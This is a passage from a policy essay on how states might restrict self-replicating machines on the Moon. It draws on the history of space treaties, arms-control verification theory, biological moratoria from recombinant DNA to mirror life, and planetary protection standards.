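Canada proposed a separate ban in the spring of 1962. A committee of American officials advised Kennedy to oppose it because it included no inspections. Kennedy asked whether they had considered a declaration under which each side would check the other's compliance itself, and they had not fully studied the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that such a ban would hamper American programmes, set a precedent for arms control without inspection and let the Soviet Union develop a weapon in secret. Kennedy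 overruled them on 2 October.

He had good reasons to do without inspection. Officials thought American tracking systems were adequate for detecting launches and objects in orbit, according to a treaty history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Kennedy had also told the committee to avoid compromising classified programmes, and inspectors looking for bombs would have seen American spy satellites too. The CIA worried that Moscow would demand a ban on those satellites as part of the deal. Buono considers the Soviet Union's tacit acceptance of them the biggest American gain from the agreement.

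The United States also kept the option of abandoning restraint. A planning paper in the State Department's published records recommended keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space only as long as the Soviet Union did the same. In August 1963, Kennedy gave top priority to an Air Force project for attacking satellites, partly as a precaution.

Tracking was the least secure of these reasons. Radar could find a satellite but couldn't show whether it carried a warhead, and in 1962 the CIA called its own ability to identify Soviet military space programmes poor. The United States could probably accept that uncertainty, because one hidden warhead would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with missiles on the ground. The same uncertainty would be much harder to accept with replicators, because one hidden seed could grow into many machines.

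When American officials approached the Soviet government on 17 October 1962 about banning nuclear weapons from orbit, it refused unless the United States gave up its foreign bases. Eleven months later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government was ready to accept a ban. In the meantime the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and the Soviet Union was getting more use from its own spy satellites. On 17 October 1963 the Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

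### The two drafts of 1966

The resolution was not binding. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned that states would need a treaty about the Moon within a few years. Six weeks later a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing there. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. *The Province of All Mankind* recounts that Goldberg later estimated the two drafts were already 80 per cent in agreement, partly because both had copied from the Antarctic Treaty and earlier UN resolutions. United Nations records show that delegates considered each Soviet article alongside its American counterpart.

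They had to settle four main differences.

| Issue | American draft or position | Soviet draft or position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | The Moon and other celestial bodies | All of outer space | All of outer space |
| Reports on activities | Required | Not mentioned | Required as far as feasible and practicable |
| Access to bases on the Moon | Full access at all times | Visits on a basis of reciprocity | Reciprocity, with advance notice |
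| Tracking stations abroad | Each host country decides | Equal access for all parties | Each host considers requests and decides |

Widening the area did not interfere with American plans. Tracking stations mattered more to the Soviet Union, because America's allies hosted American stations and might refuse Soviet ones. But Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia objected to opening their territory, and Soviet officials disliked the idea of American stations on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for tracking stations in return for its wording on visits to lunar bases.

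Both countries also gave up the right to claim lunar territory and to build military bases there. A State Department paper argued that territorial claims would carry existing conflicts into space and restrict access to other worlds. In 1966 neither government could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so a ban on claims also protected whichever country arrived second.

According to The Space Review, the Joint Chiefs also failed to get a loophole they had sought in 1963, which could have allowed some nuclear weapons in space. Article IV ruled it out by naming nuclear weapons as well as weapons of mass destruction.

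The treaty avoided the harder commercial subjects. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a quick agreement, partly to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War and partly to keep communications satellites, which were already a business, out of the negotiations. According to the State Department's *167. Editorial Note*, delegates were still discussing at the end of November how to define outer space and how to regulate uses that the treaty did not prohibit. The final text does not define outer space or specify who may own minerals taken from the Moon. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 19 December, and the American Senate later approved it by 88 votes to none.

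### The Moon Agreement

Under Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement, the Moon and its natural resources are "the common heritage of mankind", and no state, company or person can own resources that are still in place. When mining is about to become feasible, the parties undertake to set up an international regime to govern it. One purpose of the regime would be to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have contributed to exploration. The same rules apply to every other body in the solar system except the Earth.

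American diplomats had helped to negotiate the text, but opposition soon grew in the United States. The L5 Society, founded in 1975 to promote human settlements in space, hired the Washington lobbyist Leigh Ratiner and urged its members to write to senators. Drexler, who later drew attention to the danger of runaway replicators, took part in the campaign. Opponents argued that nobody would invest in a lunar mine if a body that did not yet exist might redistribute the proceeds. Some read the agreement as a *moratorium*, a temporary or conditional ban, although the text does not forbid mining in the meantime.

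The two leading members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee came out against the agreement, and the United States never signed it. It is hard to judge how much the L5 Society achieved, because mining companies were fighting a similar clause in the law of the sea negotiations. Neither the Society nor anyone else had a lunar business to protect, but the hope of future settlement was enough to create an organised opposition. The Soviet Union stayed out too, and Buono notes that both superpowers continued to defend a right to exploit resources on the Moon.

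The Moon Agreement came into force in 1984 and has never had more than 18 parties. The United States, Russia, China, India and Japan have all landed spacecraft on the Moon, but none of them is a party. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and left a year later, which reduced the number to 17. Six months before giving notice, it had signed the Artemis Accords, which are much more favorable to mining space resources. Many observers saw a connection, although Australia belongs to both, so signing the Accords does not force a country to leave the Agreement.

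### The Artemis Accords

The Artemis Accords are political commitments that the United States and seven partners launched in 2020. Mauritius became the 70th signatory on 17 July 2026, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). The signatories promise to apply the Outer Space Treaty in broadly similar ways, to be open about their plans and to avoid harmful interference. They also affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The accords are not binding and have no body to enforce them, and China and Russia have not signed.

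Signing the accords is easy for a government, since it mostly reaffirms duties it already has and doesn't have to give up anything it planned to do on the Moon. Members work out details in workshops and joint missions, and they could use those meetings to agree on giving notice of self-replicating equipment. But the accords could also help a replicator's owner, because they allow signatories to announce safety zones around their operations, where others should coordinate with them before acting. If a factory kept growing, its owner could keep asking for a larger zone.

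### Transparency and security

Rival states could save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main difficulty is inspection. Each side needs to see enough to catch the other cheating, but a state that lets inspectors see that much may also show its enemy how to defeat it.

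Their model has two states. One can arm in secret, and the other offers it concessions not to. If the discount on future benefits is left out, a deal without inspectors can hold when

[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined gain from a deal. G is what the cheater gains from the new weapon compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

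The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light during the period. It includes p because, in the model, a successful programme reveals itself. If p is 10 per cent and d is 20 per cent, that chance is 28 per cent. If inspectors raise d to 90 per cent, the chance rises to 91 per cent. But inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If no level of access satisfies both sides, they make no agreement.

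This explains the scope of the 1963 test ban well. The negotiators banned the tests they could detect from outside and left out those they would have needed inspectors to detect. The same explanation also fits the ban on weapons in orbit, where inspections would have exposed spy satellites and the gain from cheating was small.

Soviet officials rejected the orbital ban in October 1962 and accepted it the following September. American tracking had probably not improved much in between. The larger change was in the Soviet government's willingness to make a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides have to be open to an agreement before the design of inspections matters. Better sensors alone would therefore not produce a treaty on replicators.

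### Dual-use technology

A *dual-use* technology serves both a permitted and a forbidden purpose. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why states manage to limit some and not others. They look at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspection, which reveals more secrets the more widely the technology is used.

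| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: satellites until 1970, long-range rockets after 1970 | Modest prospects, with little or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | A "dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970 |

Space technology went from the best position for agreement to the worst. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence believed in 1966 that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme of orbiting bombs. By the late 1970s, armed forces and companies were using satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons.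 Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, but the Americans insisted it was civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban and that inspections might reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, five of which spent at least some time in the dead zone. Only one of the five, biotechnology, produced an arms control agreement during that time, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. This is fairly strong support for the dual-use account, but governments also hate to give up a technology with many uses. Some historians explain the Outer Space Treaty by how little governments had to give up. Walter McDougall, for example, thought it had "no substance" as a protection against weapons in space, and many scholars believe that nobody would have signed it if such weapons had been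 practical. For early satellites, this account and the dual-use account predict the same result.

Neither theory explains the failure of the Moon Agreement. Mining equipment on the Moon would be fairly easy to observe, and few military secrets would be nearby. States disagreed over who would receive the proceeds. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model does not cover bans that sacrifice civilian value, as a ban on profitable replicators would. In their example, the great powers between the world wars could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic loss might have been too great.

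Vaynman and Volpe exclude "means of production" from their study, and a replicator is mainly a means of production. They say most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, and that states have made no agreements to limit them. They warn against counting this as support for their theory, because states gain little from jointly restraining such technologies. Replicators may differ in this respect, because one that spread out of control could harm every state.

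### Before and after replicators become profitable

Until replicators are profitable, they would resemble nuclear technology in the 1960s. They would have few uses, but outsiders would struggle to tell a full replicator from an ordinary robotic factory. States accepted intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, partly because inspectors learned little about their other military forces. A similar agreement on replicators might be possible while the equipment is rare and separate from military systems.

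Once replicators supply fuel, metals or satellites, they move towards the dead zone. Inspectors would see commercial secrets and perhaps military ones, and owners would have income to defend. The gain from cheating could be far larger than with orbiting bombs if one state outgrew all its rivals, as MacAskill fears. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, a larger gain from cheating (G) requires a better chance of detection, but the number of ordinary machines would make detection harder.

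Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use technologies in the dead zone, which they expect to include AI, rather than whether states have them. They accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Such a rule might work for a factory that strays into another country's mining area, but it would be a poor defence against a replicator that nobody could recall.

Agreement probably becomes harder once someone expects to profit, even if the profit is far off. The L5 Society opposed the Moon Agreement when lunar mining was decades away. SpaceX, which plans to build lunar factories, has far more money to spend on lobbying than the L5 Society had. If those factories come to depend on self-replicating machines, the easiest time to agree on a limit may already be passing.

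However, governments seldom negotiate about technology they think is remote, because they have crises to deal with and may fear writing bad rules for something they don't yet understand. Shortly before the first satellite flew, the US Navy's chief lawyer, Chester Ward, compared writing space law to drawing up a highway code without knowing how cars perform. In 1961 a New York lawyer, William Hyman, wrote a "Magna Carta of Space" that would have banned war there forever, but governments took little notice. When governments did negotiate seriously, the technology was close. Gilpatric had little doubt in 1962 that either superpower could put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1966 both were preparing to land people on the Moon.

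The objection is strong, and it suggests that the period for reaching agreement is short. It begins when officials believe a technology is coming and ends when somebody powerful expects to profit from it. But states can start with something weaker than a treaty. The General Assembly declared in 1961 that countries could not claim the Moon, more than seven years before anyone walked on it, and the binding rule followed in 1967. Governments would give up about as little today by declaring against the release of replicators that nobody can stop.

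The content of an early rule also affects whether states will agree to it. The Moon Agreement, somewhat like MacAskill's threshold triggers, left its mining regime for later, and the delay alarmed investors because they could not tell what the regime would take from them. The 1967 treaty specified what it prohibited and left most commercial questions open. States would be more likely to agree to a rule on replicators if it likewise specified the forbidden kind of replication now and left the division of lunar wealth to another negotiation.

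## Moratoria on self-replicating organisms

Governments and scientists have tried several times to restrict self-replicating organisms, though nobody has yet had to restrict a self-replicating machine. Engineered bacteria, insects and plants can multiply after release, and a few kinds might be impossible to recall. Whether a restriction was legally binding has been a poor guide to whether it worked. Biologists kept to a voluntary seven-month pause, and the Soviet Union secretly broke a treaty it had helped write.

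### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species, making recombinant DNA. They could insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and so produce many copies of the gene. By 1974 researchers had done this with frog genes in *Escherichia coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so some biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people and spread.

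In April 1974, Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed a recombinant DNA experiment of his own, met with a small group of colleagues. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* that July and asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the request covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other work with the same methods could continue.

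The letter had no legal force, and nobody inspected laboratories. Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody can be certain of that, but it is plausible because few laboratories had the skills and materials, and many of the people in them knew one another. Cheating would also have brought little reward, because a biologist could get credit for an experiment only by publishing it.

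The wait was also short, because about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and put off the most dangerous ones, such as those using DNA from highly infectious organisms. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, which relied on bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama soon bred a strain that died without diaminopimelic acid, a chemical that is scarce in the human gut. The Foresight guidelines suggested a similar safeguard for nanotechnology more than 20 years later, based on dependence on an artificial "vitamin".

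In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned the recommendations into guidelines. It could withdraw grants from anyone who broke them, but this gave it no power over private companies. University committees did most of the checking. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones, but the public found out only when *Science* reported the episode months later.

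NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special precautions. By then researchers had put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. Genentech, a company founded in 1976, had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978, and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982. Both the evidence and commercial incentives favoured relaxing the rules, so the episode does not show whether biologists would have kept to strict rules if the danger had proved real.

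### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference, and nearly 190 states now belong to it. It bans them from ever developing, producing or keeping microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

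The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept these terms partly because President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, after officials concluded that they added little to a nuclear arsenal.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed drugs and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. The lack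 of inspections therefore hid the Soviet violation and also let people inside the programme think they were only keeping up with the Americans.

An accident nearly exposed the programme early on. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised the matter in 1980, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some leading American scientists found this plausible. The first detailed account of Biopreparat came in 1989 from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and scientists who visited Sverdlovsk showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

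An enormous violation went on for 14 years before a defector described it. In that time, a 100-tonne seed that doubled in mass every year would grow to about 1.6 million tonnes.

From 1995 to 2001, states negotiated over adding inspections to the Convention. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman's account of why arms control is rare fits this case closely. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would develop an AI-based verification system, but the Convention still has no verification system. The Convention has had some effect on what governments will defend in public, since none now openly claims a right to have biological weapons.

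### Seeds engineered to be sterile

In one case governments restrained a technology that would have *prevented* copying. In March 1998 the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a way to make crops whose seeds would not grow. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The company adds a gene for a toxin that is active only in a ripening seed, and puts a stretch of DNA in front of it as a block.
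2. It grows as much seed as it needs while the block is in place.
3. Before selling the seed, it applies a chemical that triggers an enzyme to cut out the block.
4. The farmer's crop grows normally, but the toxin kills the embryos in the next generation of seed.

A crop engineered to produce sterile seeds has a generation limit of one. Some supporters recommended the method because it could keep engineered genes from spreading. But farmers who grew the crop would be unable to save seed for the following year and would have to buy more from the company. Hundreds of millions of people in poor countries depend on saved seed. Campaigners named the method "Terminator", and in October 1999 Monsanto, which had been trying to buy the seed company Delta and Pine Land, promised not to sell sterile seeds.

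The Convention on Biological Diversity is a 1992 treaty that almost every country except the United States has joined. In Nairobi in May 2000, its parties recommended that governments approve no field tests of such seeds until there was enough scientific data to justify them, and no commercial use until further studies had looked at ecological and economic effects. The recommendation was not binding, and the Convention left checking to national regulators. India and Brazil passed their own laws against the technology. In 2006 the parties kept the recommendation after farmers protested against a proposal to judge applications case by case.

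No company has ever sold the seeds. The Convention is only partly responsible for this, because Monsanto made its promise seven months before the Nairobi decision. Enforcement was also easy, since seed companies need permission for field trials and farmers notice when their seed fails to sprout.

The dispute matters for replicators because Ellery's generation limit, or a required import from Earth, would leave the owner of a lunar factory just as dependent on a supplier. Engineers would call either one a safeguard, but a government that had bought such a factory might see itself in the farmer's position, especially if one country or company controlled the supply. A rule requiring a named import would therefore be easier to accept if buyers had several suppliers, or a guarantee that nobody could cut them off for commercial or political reasons.

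### Gene drives

A *gene drive* is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because almost all of a carrier's offspring inherit it, instead of the usual half. An engineered drive includes the instructions for a molecular cutter. When an insect inherits the drive from one parent, the cutter breaks the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the break by copying in the drive. In the ideal case, with random mating, perfect copying and no harm to the carrier,

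share of chromosomes without the drive = (starting share)^(2^generations)

If released insects brought the drive to 1 per cent of the chromosomes in a population and it spread perfectly, the share of chromosomes without it would fall from 99 per cent to about 8 per cent after eight generations and 0.6 per cent after nine. Mosquitoes can go through that many generations in about a year. Real drives spread less perfectly, partly because some insects develop resistance, but a small release could still change a species across national borders. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

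More than 160 organisations called for a moratorium on gene drives in 2016, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Mexico. The parties did not agree to one. In their decision, they noted only that the convention's earlier wording on precaution could also apply to some organisms with gene drives.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2018 decision was more specific. It called on governments to consider releases, including experimental ones, only after a scientifically sound assessment of each case and with measures in place to limit the risks. Where appropriate, they should also seek the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. These conditions would allow a careful release, and each government judges for itself whether it has met them. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) quoted Guy Kastler of La Via Campesina, an international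 peasants' movement, as saying the United Nations "should have decided a clear moratorium".

Support for broader restrictions then weakened. At the 2024 meeting in Colombia, governments welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which favours the research, praised the guidance as consistent with good international practice. An expert group had proposed deeper assessments of several technologies, but negotiators dropped the proposal after strong opposition, according to Third World Network, which is critical of genetic engineering. The negotiators did set up a new expert group on synthetic biology, the redesign of living things.

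In October 2025 members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments, conservation groups and indigenous peoples' organisations, voted on a moratorium at their congress in Abu Dhabi. The motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), targeted modified wild organisms "capable of replication and transmission" and would have covered gene drives and engineered communities of microbes. It lost by a single vote, according to Beyond GM (2025), which campaigns against genetic engineering. Members also adopted IUCN's first policy on synthetic biology in conservation, with 88 per cent in favour according to Revive & Restore (2025), which supports the technology. Neither vote could bind a government, but the narrow defeat shows that a moratorium still had wide support among conservationists.

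Governments were just as divided in August 2026. The draft decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) had disputed wording in square brackets, including a choice between "reminding" and "urging" countries to take a precautionary approach. It also contained two opposing paragraphs on whether to set up another expert group. None of its operative paragraphs proposed a moratorium. At the end of October, the parties adopted decisions in Yerevan on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms. The Convention on Biological Diversity's announcement did not include the terms of either decision.

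Nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the wild by 2025. The state of the technology and the actions of national governments explain this at least as much as the Convention does. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government halted the work of Target Malaria, a research project that had just released modified mosquitoes there, even though the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. The government had authority over the site and could stop the work within days, which the Convention's 196 parties, negotiating by consensus, had not managed in a decade.

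### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror organism* would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

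In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the work. Some of them had been trying to build mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the project. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes another synthetic biologist, John Glass, as saying in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" on how bad an idea mirror life is. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025.

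Nobody can build a mirror organism yet. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years and describes policy discussions as still emerging. Cara (2026) reported in June, in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that some scientists are pressing for a ban or tight restrictions. So far the commitments are promises by researchers and recommendations by advisers, and no international inspector checks them.

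Keeping the promises means giving up little at present because the useful products are mirror *molecules*. The body's enzymes break these down slowly, which could make them long-lasting drugs, and chemists can make small ones without any mirror organism. Researchers disagree about the steps between mirror molecules and mirror organisms. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, would make large mirror proteins much easier to produce, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Chip-making equipment on the Moon would raise the same problem, because it has ordinary uses but could also bring a factory to full closure.

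### Why some restrictions held

Four conditions seem to have helped: few people could do the work, they expected little profit from it, others could see what they were doing, and the scientists themselves were willing to wait.

| Case | Capable actors | Expected gain | Visibility | Scientists' view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few laboratories | Mostly scientific credit | High, through publication | Leaders wanted to wait | Held for seven months |
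| Soviet biological weapons | Few states | Military | Very low | Worked for the state in secret | Broken |
| Sterile seeds | Few companies | Commercial, high | High in fields | Divided | No commercial use |
| Gene drives | A growing number of laboratories | Mainly public health | High once released | Divided | No moratorium |
| Mirror life | None yet | Low, except for mirror molecules | Uncertain | Most oppose creating it | Untested |

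The recombinant DNA pause is the best evidence that voluntary restraint can work, because biologists could already do the experiments and chose to wait. Restraint on mirror life is much weaker evidence, because it is easy to promise not to build something that nobody yet knows how to build.

A small number of capable actors was clearly not enough to ensure restraint, since the Soviet Union was one of very few states that could run such a large weapons programme. Soviet leaders believed that a weapon had military value even if it was kept secret, whereas the biologists of 1974 could not advance their careers with secret experiments.

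Whether a moratorium holds may depend less on low profit than on who has to cooperate. Seed companies expected to make money from sterile seeds, but they needed farmers to buy them and regulators to approve them, and both could refuse. A company that sent a replicator to the Moon for its own use would not need customers, though it would still need a launch permit.

There are only five cases, and the conditions tended to occur together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The timing is more suggestive, since the strict rules on recombinant DNA lasted only a few years after companies began to invest, and by then the evidence had made them look unnecessary. For a moratorium on replicators to last longer, somebody would have to keep showing that the danger was real.

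### Where the comparison breaks down

Rules are in one respect easier to enforce in space than in biology. A biologist can do dangerous work in an ordinary building and carry the result out in a vial, but a replicator has to leave Earth on a rocket. Only a handful of countries and companies can land heavy cargo on the Moon, and everyone with good sensors can see the launch. However, observers cannot tell from outside what a robotic factory is able to do, just as they could not with a Soviet vaccine plant.

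Engineers building self-replicating machines for space are likely to be less afraid of their work than biologists were, and may therefore feel less need to restrain themselves. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 would have been among the first people infected if something had gone wrong, and a mirror bacterium would threaten its makers along with everyone else. Machines multiplying on the Moon would make nobody ill. They would first harm rivals, by occupying the best sites, and their owner might regard that growth as a success.

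The owner of a lunar factory would also give up more by containing it than Genentech did by containing its bacteria. Genentech could sell insulin made by a weakened strain of *E. coli* that could not live in the wild, because making insulin did not require the bacteria to spread. The factory's owner would be giving up the growth that made the factory worth sending.

Organisms are harder to control with a safety rule in one respect, because they evolve. A mutation that frees a bacterium from its dependence on an artificial vitamin gives it an immediate advantage outside the laboratory, and its descendants inherit the change. Error correction could make machines much less prone to such changes, so the main worry would be deliberate changes by their owners.

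The greatest difference may be how quickly researchers could learn whether a restriction was still needed. *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes, producing more than 25,000 generations in a year, and researchers in the 1970s could test their fears on mice in a sealed laboratory. A factory that takes a year to copy itself would need 13 years to reach the end of Ellery's shorter tail. Much of that testing would have to take place on the Moon, because engineers can reproduce its gravity on Earth only for moments at a time. A moratorium that lasted until the evidence was in could therefore run for decades while companies pressed to end it. Gathering the evidence would also require someone to launch the kind of machine that the moratorium was meant to stop.

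## Turning a principle into a measurable standard: planetary protection

A government that wanted to restrict replicators before the evidence was complete would have to decide how much risk to accept and what to measure. Space scientists have already done both for microbes. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds but does not define the term, so engineers needed a limit they could test. An ordinary Mars lander may now carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Scientists took more than 30 years to get from the treaty's phrase to that limit.

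### From a committee to a number

Concern about contaminating the Moon and planets is older than spaceflight. In 1957 the United States National Academy of Sciences asked the International Council for Science, a federation of scientific bodies, to study the problem. In 1958 the council set up a committee called CETEX, which recommended a code of conduct for space missions, and COSPAR was founded to coordinate the research. NASA adopted rules for the Moon, Mars and Venus in 1963, and COSPAR followed a year later, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018).

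COSPAR's interim limits of 1964 were probabilities. A lander had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism, and an unsterilised flyby craft or orbiter could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident. These limits were in use three years before the treaty opened for signature, so diplomats could leave "harmful contamination" vague while scientists supplied the detail. The National Academies found that states have never seriously disagreed about what the phrase means.

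NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in September 2026 that the choice of 1 in 10,000 reflected what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve at the time. The choice had little to do with how much contamination would be harmful. Cowing (2026) reproduces his text in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*.

In 1969 COSPAR began limiting the total chance that a planet would be contaminated during the "period of biological exploration", the years in which scientists expected to be searching it for life. The new guideline set that chance at 1 in 1,000, shared among all missions to the planet. Ten missions that each carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 would use it up, so anyone setting a limit for a single mission had to guess how many others would fly. A per-mission limit avoids that guess but lets the total risk grow with the number of missions. A thousand missions at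 1 in 10,000 each would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of contaminating the planet.

Planners expected the period to end, because they thought astronauts would reach Mars soon after the first robots. It now runs for 50 years from the launch of each spacecraft, so every new mission extends it.

### Multiplying the chances

To find out whether a mission met such a limit, engineers used a method that the physicist Sidney Coleman and Carl Sagan published in 1965. In simplified form,

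expected number of microbes that grow = microbes carried × chance of survival and release × chance of reaching a habitable place × chance of growth

Suppose a lander carries 300,000 microbes. One in 1,000 survives the journey and gets out of the spacecraft, one in 10,000 of those reaches somewhere habitable, and one in 1,000 of those can grow there:

300,000 × 10^-3 × 10^-4 × 10^-3 = 3 × 10^-5

The first step leaves 300 microbes, the second an average of 0.03 and the third 0.00003. An expected number this small is nearly equal to the chance that at least one microbe grows, as the National Academies explained in a 2000 report on Jupiter's moon Europa. The lander therefore has a 3 in 100,000 chance of contaminating the planet, about a third of what a 10^-4 limit allows.

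That margin is small given that nobody knows the chance of a microbe growing on Mars to within a factor of ten. If one microbe in 100 could grow, instead of one in 1,000, the result would be 3 × 10^-4 and the lander would fail the standard.

The 2000 report's example for Europa came to 3.8 × 10^-5, which also passed. In the National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012), another committee criticized the calculation because it thought almost none of the factors could be estimated to within even a few powers of ten. It also found that the calculation counted some deaths twice. One factor was for microbes killed by radiation and vacuum on the way to Jupiter, and another was for microbes killed by radiation near Europa. But microbes that survive the first are likely to be tough enough to survive the second. Multiplying the two factors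 as if they were unrelated reduced the estimated number of survivors by a factor of between a million and a hundred billion, which made the mission look safer than anyone could justify.

The committee recommended a series of yes-or-no questions instead. Engineers would ask, for example, whether current data show that a microbe could not get from the surface to a habitable place. One clear "yes" would exempt the mission from the strictest procedures. If every answer was "no", the mission would need stringent sterilisation or might have to be cancelled. This method is cruder than multiplying estimates for each factor, but it avoids a reassuring overall figure that conceals a bad guess about one of them.

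The other way to be cautious is to drop the most uncertain factor. For Europa Clipper, a probe launched in 2024, NASA counted it as contamination if a single living microbe reached liquid water, even if the microbe did not grow, according to Astrobiology's *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024). This amounts to setting the chance of growth at 1.

### Categories and spore counts

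NASA had its own doubts about the numbers and reviewed the method in 1982. In 1984, COSPAR replaced the 1 in 1,000 criterion with a scheme based on where a mission was going and what it would do there. The current version, COSPAR (2026), has five categories.

| Category | Missions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | To bodies of little interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io and some asteroids | Brief documentation |
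| II | To the Moon, Venus, comets and the giant planets | Documentation, and for lunar landers a list of certain organic materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and most icy worlds | Clean-room assembly and a limit on accidental impact or on microbes |
| IV | Landers on Mars and most icy worlds | Limits on microbes, with sampling or a calculation to prove compliance |
| V | Any mission that brings samples back to Earth | Strict containment if the samples might hold life |

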